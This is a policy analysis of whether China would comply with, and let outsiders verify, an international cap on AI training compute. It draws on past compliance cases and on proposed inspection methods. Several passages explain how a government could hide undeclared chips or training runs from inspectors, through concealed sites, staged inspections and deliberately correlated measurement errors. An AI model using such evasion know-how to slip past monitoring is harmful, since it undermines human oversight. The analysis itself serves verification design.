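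China's nuclear exports include a rare case in which a foreign government had to judge whether a state-owned firm had acted alone. In 1995 a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation sold about 5,000 ring magnets, parts for machines that enrich uranium, to a Pakistani laboratory closed to inspectors. American officials said they had no evidence that China's senior leaders had approved the sale. In May 1996 the Clinton administration decided against sanctions, after China promised not to help uninspected nuclear facilities. The decision counts against the expectation that foreign governments will blame Beijing whenever a tightly controlled industry breaks a rule. But the administration also wanted good trade relations, which gave it a reason to accept that the firm had acted alone.

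### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

In the other cases, the Chinese government could claim to be policing other people, but the main suspects in commercial hacking were its own soldiers and intelligence officers. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American companies. The United States prepared sanctions the following year, and in September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online, or knowingly support such theft, to help its own companies.

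The best public measurements came from security companies that monitored their customers' networks. In June 2016 one of them, FireEye, reported that break-ins by groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline had started by mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Possible causes include the criminal charges, Xi's reorganization of the military, and his campaign against corruption, which made it riskier for officers to hack for private profit. Some groups may also have become harder to detect, which would have lowered FireEye's count.

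American officials said the improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, but that there were far fewer attacks than before 2015. The next month prosecutors charged two men with hacking technology companies to reach their clients' data, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations.

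The wording of the agreement made violations hard to prove. Both governments could still spy for national security, so an accuser had to show why a hacker had taken a file as well as who had taken it. A stolen jet engine design, for example, could help an air force or an airliner manufacturer. Intent would be just as hard to prove under an AI limit that allowed a company to train models for medical research but not for cyberattacks. The accuser would probably also have less evidence, because a hacked company can examine its own computers, while outsiders don't automatically have a record of what a data center trained.

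The US government cited cyber theft among its reasons for the tariffs it began imposing on China in 2018. Those tariffs were also a response to other trade practices, so it's hard to say how much they punished Beijing for breaking its promise on cyber theft.

### How the cases compare

| Commitment | Likely violators | Could outsiders measure it? | Cost to Beijing of enforcing | Cost to Beijing of noncompliance |
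|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Small private plants and foam makers | Yes, from neighboring countries, but years late | Low | Embarrassment, no formal penalty |
| Finished fentanyl | Private sellers | Fairly well, at the American border | Low | Strained relations and threats of trade penalties |
| Fentanyl precursors | Private chemical firms and brokers | Poorly, because the chemicals have lawful uses | Moderate, since checks burden a large export industry | Tariffs until February 2026, sanctions on some firms |
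| Chemical and nuclear declarations | State bodies, state-owned firms and some private ones | Only at declared sites | Low at civilian sites, high at military ones | Little so far |
| Commercial hacking | The state's own agencies and contractors | Partly, inside the victims' networks | High, because Beijing would give up useful secrets | Criminal charges, and part of the reason for tariffs |

China complied best where enforcement demanded little of Beijing and outsiders could measure the result. It faced almost no penalties over CFC-11 emissions, which it curbed, and larger ones over precursors and hacking, where its record is worse. This does not mean that penalties fail, since foreign governments impose the heaviest ones where they are least satisfied with China's compliance.

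The closest precedent for an AI limit depends on who might break it. For small clusters, it is the trade in precursor chemicals. Like those chemicals, chips have mostly lawful uses, and brokers can relabel and reroute them. If Beijing sincerely wanted the limit, enforcement might also resemble the CFC-11 case, with years of neglect, a denial when foreigners complained, and then a fast crackdown.

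For the largest training runs, the hacking agreement is a better guide than the case of the foam factories. The state itself might want the results of such a run, so North and Weingast's commitment problem applies fully, while it hardly matters for a foam factory in Hebei. An AI limit would be easier to monitor than the hacking agreement in one respect, because a run above a high ceiling needs a very large site and outsiders would at least know where to look, whereas a hacking team needs only a few people and ordinary computers.

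### Why the cases give no compliance rate

These four cases are too few to show how often China keeps its commitments. One could count CFC-11 and the 2019 fentanyl order as kept, and precursors and hacking as broken. Even if the four were a random sample of all China's commitments, two kept out of four would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

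These cases are famous because foreign governments cared about them, and usually because something had gone wrong, so they are not a random sample. China has joined treaties in almost every area of environmental policy, and Yang describes its record there as good. Adding those treaties would raise the compliance rate, but nobody measures compliance with most treaties as carefully as scientists measure gases, so some apparent successes may be unnoticed violations. Without the two stations downwind of Shandong, outsiders would have had much less evidence against the factories there.

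The score would also depend on the date of the assessment. Anyone who judged the CFC-11 promise in 2012 or 2020 would probably have said China had kept it, but anyone who knew the facts in 2016 would have said it was broken. Chinese firms broke the rule for several years before officials enforced it. A single score for the whole period would not show that delay, which matters most for AI.

The commitments also differed in how much they required of China. Beijing gave up little by banning a drug with few lawful uses or closing workshops that made an obsolete gas. The commitment on hacking required the most and has the worst record. None of the commitments required China to hold back an industry it treats as a national priority.

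## Technical studies of what foreign inspectors could confirm

Air sampling, which scientists used to catch the CFC-11 factories, could not detect a forbidden training run, so foreign governments would need other ways to check an AI limit. Researchers have proposed many, often with the United States and China in mind. Several of these methods would work better with China's own records, but the Chinese state keeps those records, and it is the party that foreign governments would want to check.

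### How inspection would work

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short science brief, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because even developers struggle to establish many properties of their own models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, says inspectors must confirm both that owners use their declared chips as they claim and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing, whether in a known data center or a hidden one.

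In most proposals, each government first declares its large clusters, chips and training runs. Inspectors then test these declarations in several ways.

Foreign inspectors could visit the sites, count the chips, compare serial numbers and install cameras. The IAEA does something similar at nuclear plants, using more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, cites those figures as a precedent.

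Inspectors could also track each chip from the factory to the data center. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry and a chain of custody that records every handover. Some chips could also help prove their location. Signals travel through fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a trusted server receives a chip's reply within two milliseconds of querying it, the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply but not speed it up, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer. However, if somebody extracts the chip's secret digital key, another machine can reply in its place.

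Inspectors could monitor what a site is doing with power sensors, which record how much electricity the machines draw, and network taps, which copy a sample of the data that passes between them. They could then rerun part of a declared training run. The developer would save copies of the model during training, and inspectors would pick a random stretch, repeat it from one saved copy and check whether the result is close to the next one. The rerun requires a computing cluster that both sides trust.

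*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) separates methods that a government can use alone from those that require access to the other country or agreements about hardware. Without Beijing's consent, foreign governments would have to rely on satellites, spies and the sales records of their own chip companies.

Much of the hardware needed to verify a treaty is years away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed for verification are the least mature. One of them is a tamper-resistant counter on the chip that adds up its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because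 inspectors' physical access to a building can often replace missing technology. Verifying a limit signed soon would therefore depend mainly on how many inspectors Beijing let into China.

### What satellites find and why small sites escape

Koopmanschap and Barten explain that satellites can find sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A cluster that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it usually needs an array of cooling towers or large water chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

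The 10 MW figure rests on one experiment, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested an automatic classifier on satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses cannot establish an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. But small clusters can have few distinctive outward features, which is a reason to expect a limit somewhere near 10 MW. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

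Epoch AI used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate sites holding about three million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (15%). It looked only for large, visible sites, so a wider search would find more. It also used sales and company records to trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, usually without learning which building they were in. It assigns the 1.12 million Chinese chips only to the country as a whole, so open sources give a foreign government a rough count of China's frontier chips but much less information about who owns them and where they are.

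As a ceiling falls, inspectors first lose the ability to find hidden chips, because the sites become smaller and more buildings resemble them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, though the first range probably misses many Chinese sites. Many other businesses also use 0.1 MW around the clock. If a country had a million such customers and a test of their electricity records wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have a thousand innocent sites to visit. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave less paperwork.

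A lower ceiling interferes much less with the other two tasks of control, tracking new chips and monitoring known halls. New chips still come from a few factories, even if a developer needs fewer of them. Chips in a monitored hall are no harder to watch, although there are more halls to watch, which costs more. If all else failed, officials could halt the factories or cut power to the halls, but they have no comparable last resort for a cluster that nobody has found.

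Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of 10 MW assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. They do not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. An owner could put the machines in an existing factory, generate power on site or build underground. Instruments that detect vibrations from cooling equipment can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be nearby, so they are no use for searching a whole country.

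### Which Chinese records would help

Domestic records are most useful where outside methods stop working. The table matches each question an inspector would ask to a Chinese record.

| Question | Chinese record | What foreigners could check without Beijing | What they would have to take from Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the sites? | Energy reviews, grid connections | Most sites above about 10 MW | Smaller sites |
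| How much power do they use? | Grid meters, energy inspections | A rough estimate from cooling equipment and heat | Exact readings |
| How many foreign chips are there? | Import approvals, customs records | Nvidia's sales, American export licenses | Which site each chip went to |
| How many Chinese chips are there? | Factory output and sales | A loose upper bound from foreign machines and parts sold to the factories | Output, customers |
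| What are the chips computing? | Load and scheduling data | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

Project approvals could reveal sites that satellites miss. In Inner Mongolia, city and county energy reviews cover projects of about 0.9 to 9.3 MW, a range in which foreigners can detect very little. Neither method helps much with smaller projects.

Foreign governments could check the official list against their own satellite images. If they found a 50 MW data center that Beijing had left out, they would have good reason to doubt the rest of the list. A perfect match would prove less, because a government that planned to cheat would be most careful to accurately list the sites it knew satellites could see. China could also legitimately omit a military site, since projects that involve state secrets need no energy review.

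Foreigners hold better records than China does on new foreign chips, because Nvidia knows what it shipped and American officials know what they licensed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would check declarations against chipmakers' sales records, including Huawei's, which would come from China. An outside government could use Chinese factories' foreign purchases of machines and memory to estimate how many chips they can make, but stockpiles and Chinese-made equipment make that estimate less reliable every year.

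A small misstatement about manufacturing could hide tens of thousands of AI chips. Suppose Chinese factories processed enough silicon for 833,000 chips and reported that 60% of them, or about 500,000, worked. If 65% really worked, the factories would have about 42,000 unreported chips. An inspector at the final testing stage could count the working chips directly. Advanced factories are few, enormous and hard to hide, so posting inspectors there would be a much smaller job than searching China for clusters. But Beijing would have to let foreigners into the industry it is trying hardest to protect from American pressure.

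Outsiders have the most difficulty checking what the chips are computing. A foreign inspector could treat the schedulers' list of jobs as a declaration and rerun a random sample of the jobs. But the list would leave out work that a company ran on its own cluster, and a state that wanted to hide a run would not list it.

Rerunning the work is also harder when the chips are Chinese, because an inspector using Huawei chips would have to consider whether they contained hidden features that produced the expected answer. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the code to run on hardware the inspector trusts. Imitating an unfamiliar chip in software is possible but, according to one expert they interviewed, takes about 10,000 times as much computing.

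A simpler idea is to make large training runs impractical, so that inspectors don't need to look at the code. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips joined by fast links but with only a slow connection to the outside. If each group writes text for users at 100,000 tokens a second, with about four bytes to a token, it needs 3.2 megabits per second, which a 10-megabit line can carry. Training a 100-billion-parameter model across several groups, with exchanges of about 200 gigabytes, would take 44 hours per exchange on the same line. Developers could narrow this large gap by compressing the exchanges or making fewer of them.

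This method would suit a foreign inspector, who would have to check only cables and switches. It would suit Chinese planners much less, because they are building fast links between distant centers so that scattered chips can train one model, and an inspector would ask them to slow those links.

Good domestic monitoring would also raise what foreign governments expect of Beijing. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government should usually notice a violation before international inspectors do, so its failure to report one could be a sign that it was involved. That inference seems fair for a campus connected to the national monitoring platform, but less fair for 500 chips in a county that Beijing struggles to supervise.

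### Balancing chips against electricity

Inspectors could check a declaration of chips by comparing it with electricity use. Suppose China declared one million AI chips at monitored sites, all running continuously at about 1 kW each, including their share of the servers. The sites should draw

1,000,000 × 1 kW = 1,000 MW.

If inspectors could measure power use only to within 5%, they could not tell 1,000 MW from 1,050 MW, and the extra 50 MW would be enough to run 50,000 undeclared chips.

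Whether 50,000 chips matter depends on the ceiling. The table is based on the assumption that the chips average a third of an H100's rated speed. Its last column gives the error that would leave enough chips in doubt to reach the ceiling within a year.

| Ceiling on one training run (operations) | Time 50,000 hidden chips would need | Error that could hide a year-long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | About 23 months | 9.5% |
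| 10^25 | About 7 days | 0.1% |
| 10^24 | About 17 hours | 0.01% |

A power measurement with a 5% error would be adequate under the highest ceiling but useless under the other two. No electricity meter in ordinary use is accurate to 0.01%, so under a strict ceiling inspectors would have to count chips and rerun computations, and could use power measurements only as a rough check.

Utilities usually measure large customers' electricity use to within 1%, so most of the uncertainty probably comes from converting electricity into a number of chips. Suppose an inspector had only the readings for whole sites, and the owners claimed a PUE of 1.2, so that a million chips would need 1,200 MW, including cooling and other losses. If the true PUE was 1.15, that power would leave about 1,043 MW for computing, enough for 43,000 extra chips.

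Idle machines create a larger gap. If half the declared chips were really idle and drew 0.2 kW each, the million chips would use 600 MW instead of 1,000. An owner who claimed they were all busy could run 400,000 undeclared chips on the other 400 MW. This is a realistic worry in China, where many local centers are underused. Chinese load data would be valuable here, but a foreign inspector would want to confirm a sample of it with separate sensors.

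Mistakes at different sites partly cancel out if they are unrelated. If the million chips were spread evenly over 100 sites and each site's reading had its own random 5% error, the error in the total would be about 0.5%, or 5,000 chips. If the same mistake affected every site, such as a wrong figure for the power each chip draws, the error would remain 5%, so a government that wanted to cheat would choose that kind of mistake.

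Baker and colleagues estimate the number of operations as well as the number of chips. They would multiply the power at each moment by the operations the chips perform per unit of energy, and add up the results over time. The inspector would then subtract the work the owner had declared and examine the remainder. This remainder is uncertain because the work done per unit of energy varies with the type of job, the temperature and the age of the chip.

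Ordinary inefficiency could look like a hidden training run. At full rated speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If a skilled team could reach half that total and the owner declared only a third of it, about 1.3 × 10^25 operations would be unexplained. That is enough for thirteen runs at a ceiling of 10^24 operations, but only 1.3% of a run at a ceiling of 10^27. Inspectors who assumed high efficiency would accuse honest but inefficient operators, while those who assumed low efficiency would make cheating easier. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators become more efficient, though a foreign government might not want to do that for Chinese data centers.

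Electricity can reveal extra chips only at the sites that inspectors are measuring. If Beijing left out both a hidden center and its electricity, the remaining figures would balance perfectly. To notice the omission, inspectors would need a count that started elsewhere:

chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped = chips at declared sites.

Suppose Chinese factories had made 500,000 chips, importers had brought in 600,000, and owners had scrapped 50,000 and exported none. China should then have 1,050,000 chips. If it declared a million, inspectors would know that 50,000 were missing but not where they were. Smuggled chips would appear in neither total, so the United States would have a reason to share what it knows about smuggling with the inspectors.

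### Random visits

Foreign inspectors could use a domestic register without trusting it by checking a random sample of its entries. If Beijing listed 300 sites and 15 of the entries were false, inspectors who visited 45 sites chosen at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one false entry. At a site with 10,000 chips, checking 100 random serial numbers would give them a 95% chance of detecting that 3% of the chips were missing.

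Inspectors could check a Chinese register against the chips themselves, which is the best answer to the worry that foreigners would only be receiving documents from the party they are checking. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which is about enforcing American export controls, points out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they already have a record of which chips should be there. A Chinese register would supply that record. Older records, such as energy files and procurement tenders, would be particularly useful because officials compiled them before anyone was negotiating an AI limit. Several offices hold copies, so rewriting them consistently would probably take a lot of work.

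Inspectors would have to check more than labels. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of anyone who shows inspectors around and confirming that the equipment works. They also suggest asking an owner at short notice to send back a particular chip, which would be difficult if the chip was no longer there.

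If private smugglers can stage an inspection, a government could stage a better one. It could also move chips between sites before inspectors arrive. Cameras, seals and same-day visits to several sites would make that harder.

Random sampling finds false entries but not missing ones. It would catch an official who had moved chips from a declared center to a secret one, because the declared center would have fewer chips than recorded. But it would never select a secret center filled with unrecorded chips. To find that center, foreign governments would need a tip and the right to visit a place that was not on the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of this kind, but they have never been used.

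The tip might come from an employee. Hundreds of people usually work on a large AI project, and others build the data center and supply its equipment. Baker and colleagues propose that many employees make routine visits of equal length to a building that inspectors control, so that nobody would know which of them had reported anything. They also suggest rewards and asylum. The plan would depend on Beijing letting its engineers talk to foreigners in private, and Baker and colleagues concede that it might not work against a government that chose loyal staff and told each of them little. It would probably work better against a company hiding a run from Beijing than against the Chinese government itself.

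### Sensors, inspectors and espionage

Beijing could reasonably suspect that foreign sensors in its data centers would collect more than compliance data. Detailed power readings might reveal what type of model a company was training, and a network tap would have access to the data itself. A visiting inspector could learn how well a building was protected. This is the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

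China has already objected to a milder form of monitoring. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed that exported AI chips be able to report their location, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. China might also object to location checks based on signal delay, although Avellar and Grunewald rate them as not invasive. To confirm that a chip was in Inner Mongolia, foreigners would also need a trusted server nearby, which in practice means on Chinese soil.

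Beijing could require Chinese chipmakers to build monitoring features into their products, perhaps faster than Washington could persuade Nvidia to do the same. Those features would help Beijing enforce a limit at home but would do little for foreign governments, which would have to trust monitoring equipment designed and made by companies under Beijing's authority. China has the same problem with American chips. Baker and colleagues therefore put more hope, at least at first, in separate devices that technicians could add to existing servers and that experts from both countries could examine.

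They describe several safeguards for such devices:

- Both countries would use the same simple, published designs and watch each other's devices being made.
- The host could take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions.
- The devices would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read them on site with an escort.
- A shared cluster could rerun training inside a room that the inspectors controlled, while the host controlled everything that left the building. The result might be no more than a "pass" or "fail".

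*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, proposes a similar arrangement. It would put narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centers and add a separate data center that both sides had checked.

These safeguards would reduce what inspectors could steal, but nobody has tested them between rival governments. The cheapest and least intrusive version would be a few meters on a campus's power supply. They would reveal little beyond how busy the campus was, and would be accurate enough for a ceiling of 10^27 if the inspectors knew the site's efficiency. A ceiling of 10^24 would require something close to a sensor on every server or chip, which would bring in more foreign equipment and put more secrets at risk.

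AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This needs no new technology, and a company would find it hard to run a large project without anyone mentioning it. But an American inspector reading DeepSeek's messages would learn its trade secrets, and American companies would have to accept the same from China. The inspectors would also miss any program run by an organization that neither side had named.

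Nuclear arms control suggests that politics could limit what inspectors are allowed to check. In 1963, the United States wanted about seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical estimates. They gave up on a complete ban and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections. An AI agreement might similarly cover only the huge sites that satellites can see.

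### What Chinese researchers say

Some Chinese scholars accept that promises about AI would need checking. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that rivals should cooperate without waiting to trust each other, and cites the seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections of the Cold War. Dong, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wants verification to be "continuous, independent, and jointly designed", and says it must be designed for states that might try to evade it. She thinks cryptography could let a developer prove what happened without revealing a model's internal values or its data.

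These ideas overlap a good deal with the safeguards that Baker and colleagues propose, but Dong applies them to the release and use of models. She would test models for dangerous abilities before release, and afterward keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. She does not discuss counting chips, inspecting data centers or capping training, so a government could accept everything in her essay and still refuse foreign inspectors at a computing campus.

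Dong also objects to verification on American terms. She says that American institutions wrote most of the current safety standards for American products, and that phrases such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect some firms and justify export controls. A ceiling on compute could easily attract the same criticism, particularly if American developers had already passed it. Chinese researchers would find it easier to defend if they had helped to set the limit and design the meters.

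Her colleagues are more cautious. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 rounds of unofficial talks between the Tsinghua center and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Sun Chenghao writes that verification difficulties and a lack of strategic trust already complicate arms-control talks, and that mutual transparency about the most sensitive capabilities is unlikely soon. He would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as shared methods for assessing risks. Xiao Qian suggests joint discussions about evaluating and testing AI models, and better communication about major incidents.

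All three work at a leading state university and published these pieces in English, so they were probably writing partly to reassure foreigners. Their essays are good evidence that a Chinese scholar can argue publicly for independent checks on AI, but weak evidence that Beijing would accept any particular check. Joint testing of models would still give engineers from both countries practice with sealed computers, shared procedures and results that reveal only a pass or a fail. Inspectors would need the same things if they ever had to rerun a Chinese company's training.

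## Official statements about what Beijing wants

The Tsinghua scholars who accept outside checks on AI speak only for themselves. Party leaders would decide whether to use China's control over energy, chips and companies to limit AI, and they have publicly called for both more computing power and safer AI. Their targets that affect officials' promotions deserve more weight than a leader's assurance to a foreign president that AI must remain under human control, because missing a target hurts an official's career, while the leader gives up almost nothing by offering the assurance.

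### Plans for more computing

The Party's Central Committee set the direction of the 15th Five-Year Plan in October 2025. It asked for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies and, in much less detail, for better AI laws and ethics rules. The full plan of March 2026 combines a larger national computing network with wider use of AI across the economy.

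Officials also intend to quadruple China's AI computing capacity by 2030, Interfax reported. If they are counting from September's total of 2,592 EFLOPS, the goal is about 10,400, which requires growth of about 39% a year. Capacity grew 146% in the past year and would reach the goal in about 18 months at that pace. Planners may expect growth to slow, but they probably mean the figure as a minimum. Chinese plans separate binding targets, such as carbon cuts, from expected ones, and computing targets have usually been expected ones.

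A limit on single training runs would not conflict with this goal. But if Beijing signed a cap on the total number of chips before 2030, its leaders would have to abandon a target they had announced.

On a tour of data centers in May 2026, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, called for both self-reliance in computing and orderly development. Beijing treats computing as a matter of national security as well as industry. It has told state-funded data centers to use Chinese chips and questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors. Treating computing as a security matter would make an AI limit easier to enforce at home, but it would also give Beijing a reason to keep foreign inspectors out.

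Deutschlandfunk (2026), citing Xinhua, reported that Party leaders and the cabinet used the central guidelines of October 2026 to call for promoting AI and building data centers, and for AI regulation that lets officials respond early to emergencies. Xi had asked the Politburo for early-warning and emergency-response systems in April 2025, so the request is at least eighteen months old. An emergency system deals with accidents that have begun, while a compute ceiling stops a training run that may never cause one, so the request is better evidence that Beijing would join an incident-reporting scheme than that it would accept a cap.

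After interviews in Shanghai in July, Graylin and colleagues reported that superiors assess regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. An AI accident could harm stability, but a mayor gains nothing on the other three measures by turning away a computing campus. Adding compliance with AI rules to these assessments would be stronger evidence of Beijing's intentions than another speech.

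### What Chinese officials mean by AI safety

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Officials have often used it to mean public order, but some official documents go much further. In September 2024 TC260, the standards committee associated with the CAC, published a framework on AI risks, including systems that copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The drafters evidently know the arguments that worry Western researchers. The framework is only guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking any rule.

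Xi's own words carry more weight, since ministries take their priorities from him. In July 2026 he gave his first keynote at the World AI Conference. According to one contributor to Graylin's collection, he described AI risks as "internal" and "external" to the systems, which roughly matches the Western distinction between losing control of an AI and people misusing it. Paul Triolo, who also attended, called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that he could have written them himself.

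People close to the regulators, however, told Graylin that in practice safety still means security and control of information. Chinese laboratories treat safety as following government rules, which they already find burdensome, and loss of control over AI is largely absent from their priorities. He expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress in Beijing, and proposals about criminals or terrorists using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks to do better.

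Both accounts could be right if Xi's language is changing faster than his regulators' work. But the kind of cooperation Graylin expects would need little control over compute. Officials could use the registration system to test finished models for dangerous knowledge, without counting chips.

### Safety bodies without powers

China's closest counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines what it does, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, centered on Tsinghua University, and includes well-connected people such as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer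 scientist Andrew Yao.

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. The American and British institutes test AI models themselves, but CnAISDA showed few signs of doing so at home. Singer and colleagues think some of its experts sincerely worry about catastrophic risks, while the government probably backs it mainly to secure a place in global discussions.

Some of its members do test models, and Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging competitors. China therefore has engineers who could check for dangerous abilities, but has given them no power to block a release. Beijing would give up much less by granting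 that power than by capping compute. It has not done so, which suggests that restraint is not a priority.

Singer and colleagues proposed judging the association's early influence by whether top leaders engaged seriously with the dangers of advanced AI and whether concrete commitments followed. Xi's keynote a year later met the first criterion. He also announced 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries and cooperation centers for Southeast Asia and Africa, but these commitments would not restrict Chinese developers. The World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries had just signed, would not restrict them either. It is headquartered in Shanghai and concentrates on spreading access to AI.

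### Export limits on Chinese models

According to reports, Beijing might restrict foreign access to China's best AI models, including unreleased ones, which would hurt Chinese companies. Graylin found that these companies earn an increasing share of their income abroad because their Chinese customers pay little for text models. A government willing to cut off that income could presumably also make companies bear the costs of an AI limit.

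But export limits would restrict foreigners' access to models, not Chinese developers' training. Beijing might want such limits in order to keep a valuable technology from rivals, and a government with that motive would be especially reluctant to let foreign inspectors read network traffic inside its laboratories. The limits would also fit poorly with Xi's promise of openness in the same month.

If Beijing adopted the limits, officials would need to know which unreleased models existed and how capable they were, so it would matter whether they asked companies how much computing power went into training.

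### The dialogue with Washington

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. Reuters reported in July that the talks would take place in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two sides met as reported, just before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the discussions as candid, constructive and part of trade consultations, but does not report what either side proposed.

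Each government published its own account at the end of the visit. The table compares them and adds what each side said after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Point | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Timing | To meet by November | "Next exchange" in November |
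| AI incidents | A communication channel between the two governments | The same |
| Vocabulary | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | The foreign ministry "respects the US side's wording" |
| Military use (November) | No major operation without a human involved | Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control |

The September accounts agree on substance. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the incident channel together as the seventh of eight results. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, uses almost the same words. Beijing called November's meeting the next exchange, which implied that September's talks had been the first, but the American administration described the November talks as inaugural.

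Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said that it attached importance to the American position, but it went on using "artificial intelligence". The ministry neither contradicted Trump nor accepted his claim. If an American official announced that Beijing had agreed to something more important, such as a ceiling on training, other governments would need to check the Chinese text before relying on the announcement.

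Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Neither statement included an offer to limit development.

### What came of the November exchange

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, said the incident channel's usefulness would depend on what counted as an incident and who was at each end. A stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in and a market crash would each need different people.

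After Trump and Xi met for an hour, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua's wording is less specific. In the passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi tells Trump that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The passage does not mention the armed forces.

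In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment in their accounts of the meeting. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a broader, non-binding document on military AI at a conference in Seoul. The safest conclusion is that Beijing accepts human control in principle but has publicly committed to it only for nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

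Trump went further on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing, and describes the trip as having mostly produced agreements to keep talking. The public accounts do not describe a separate session of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen, though officials may have held one privately. The accounts also do not answer Wu's questions about the incident channel.

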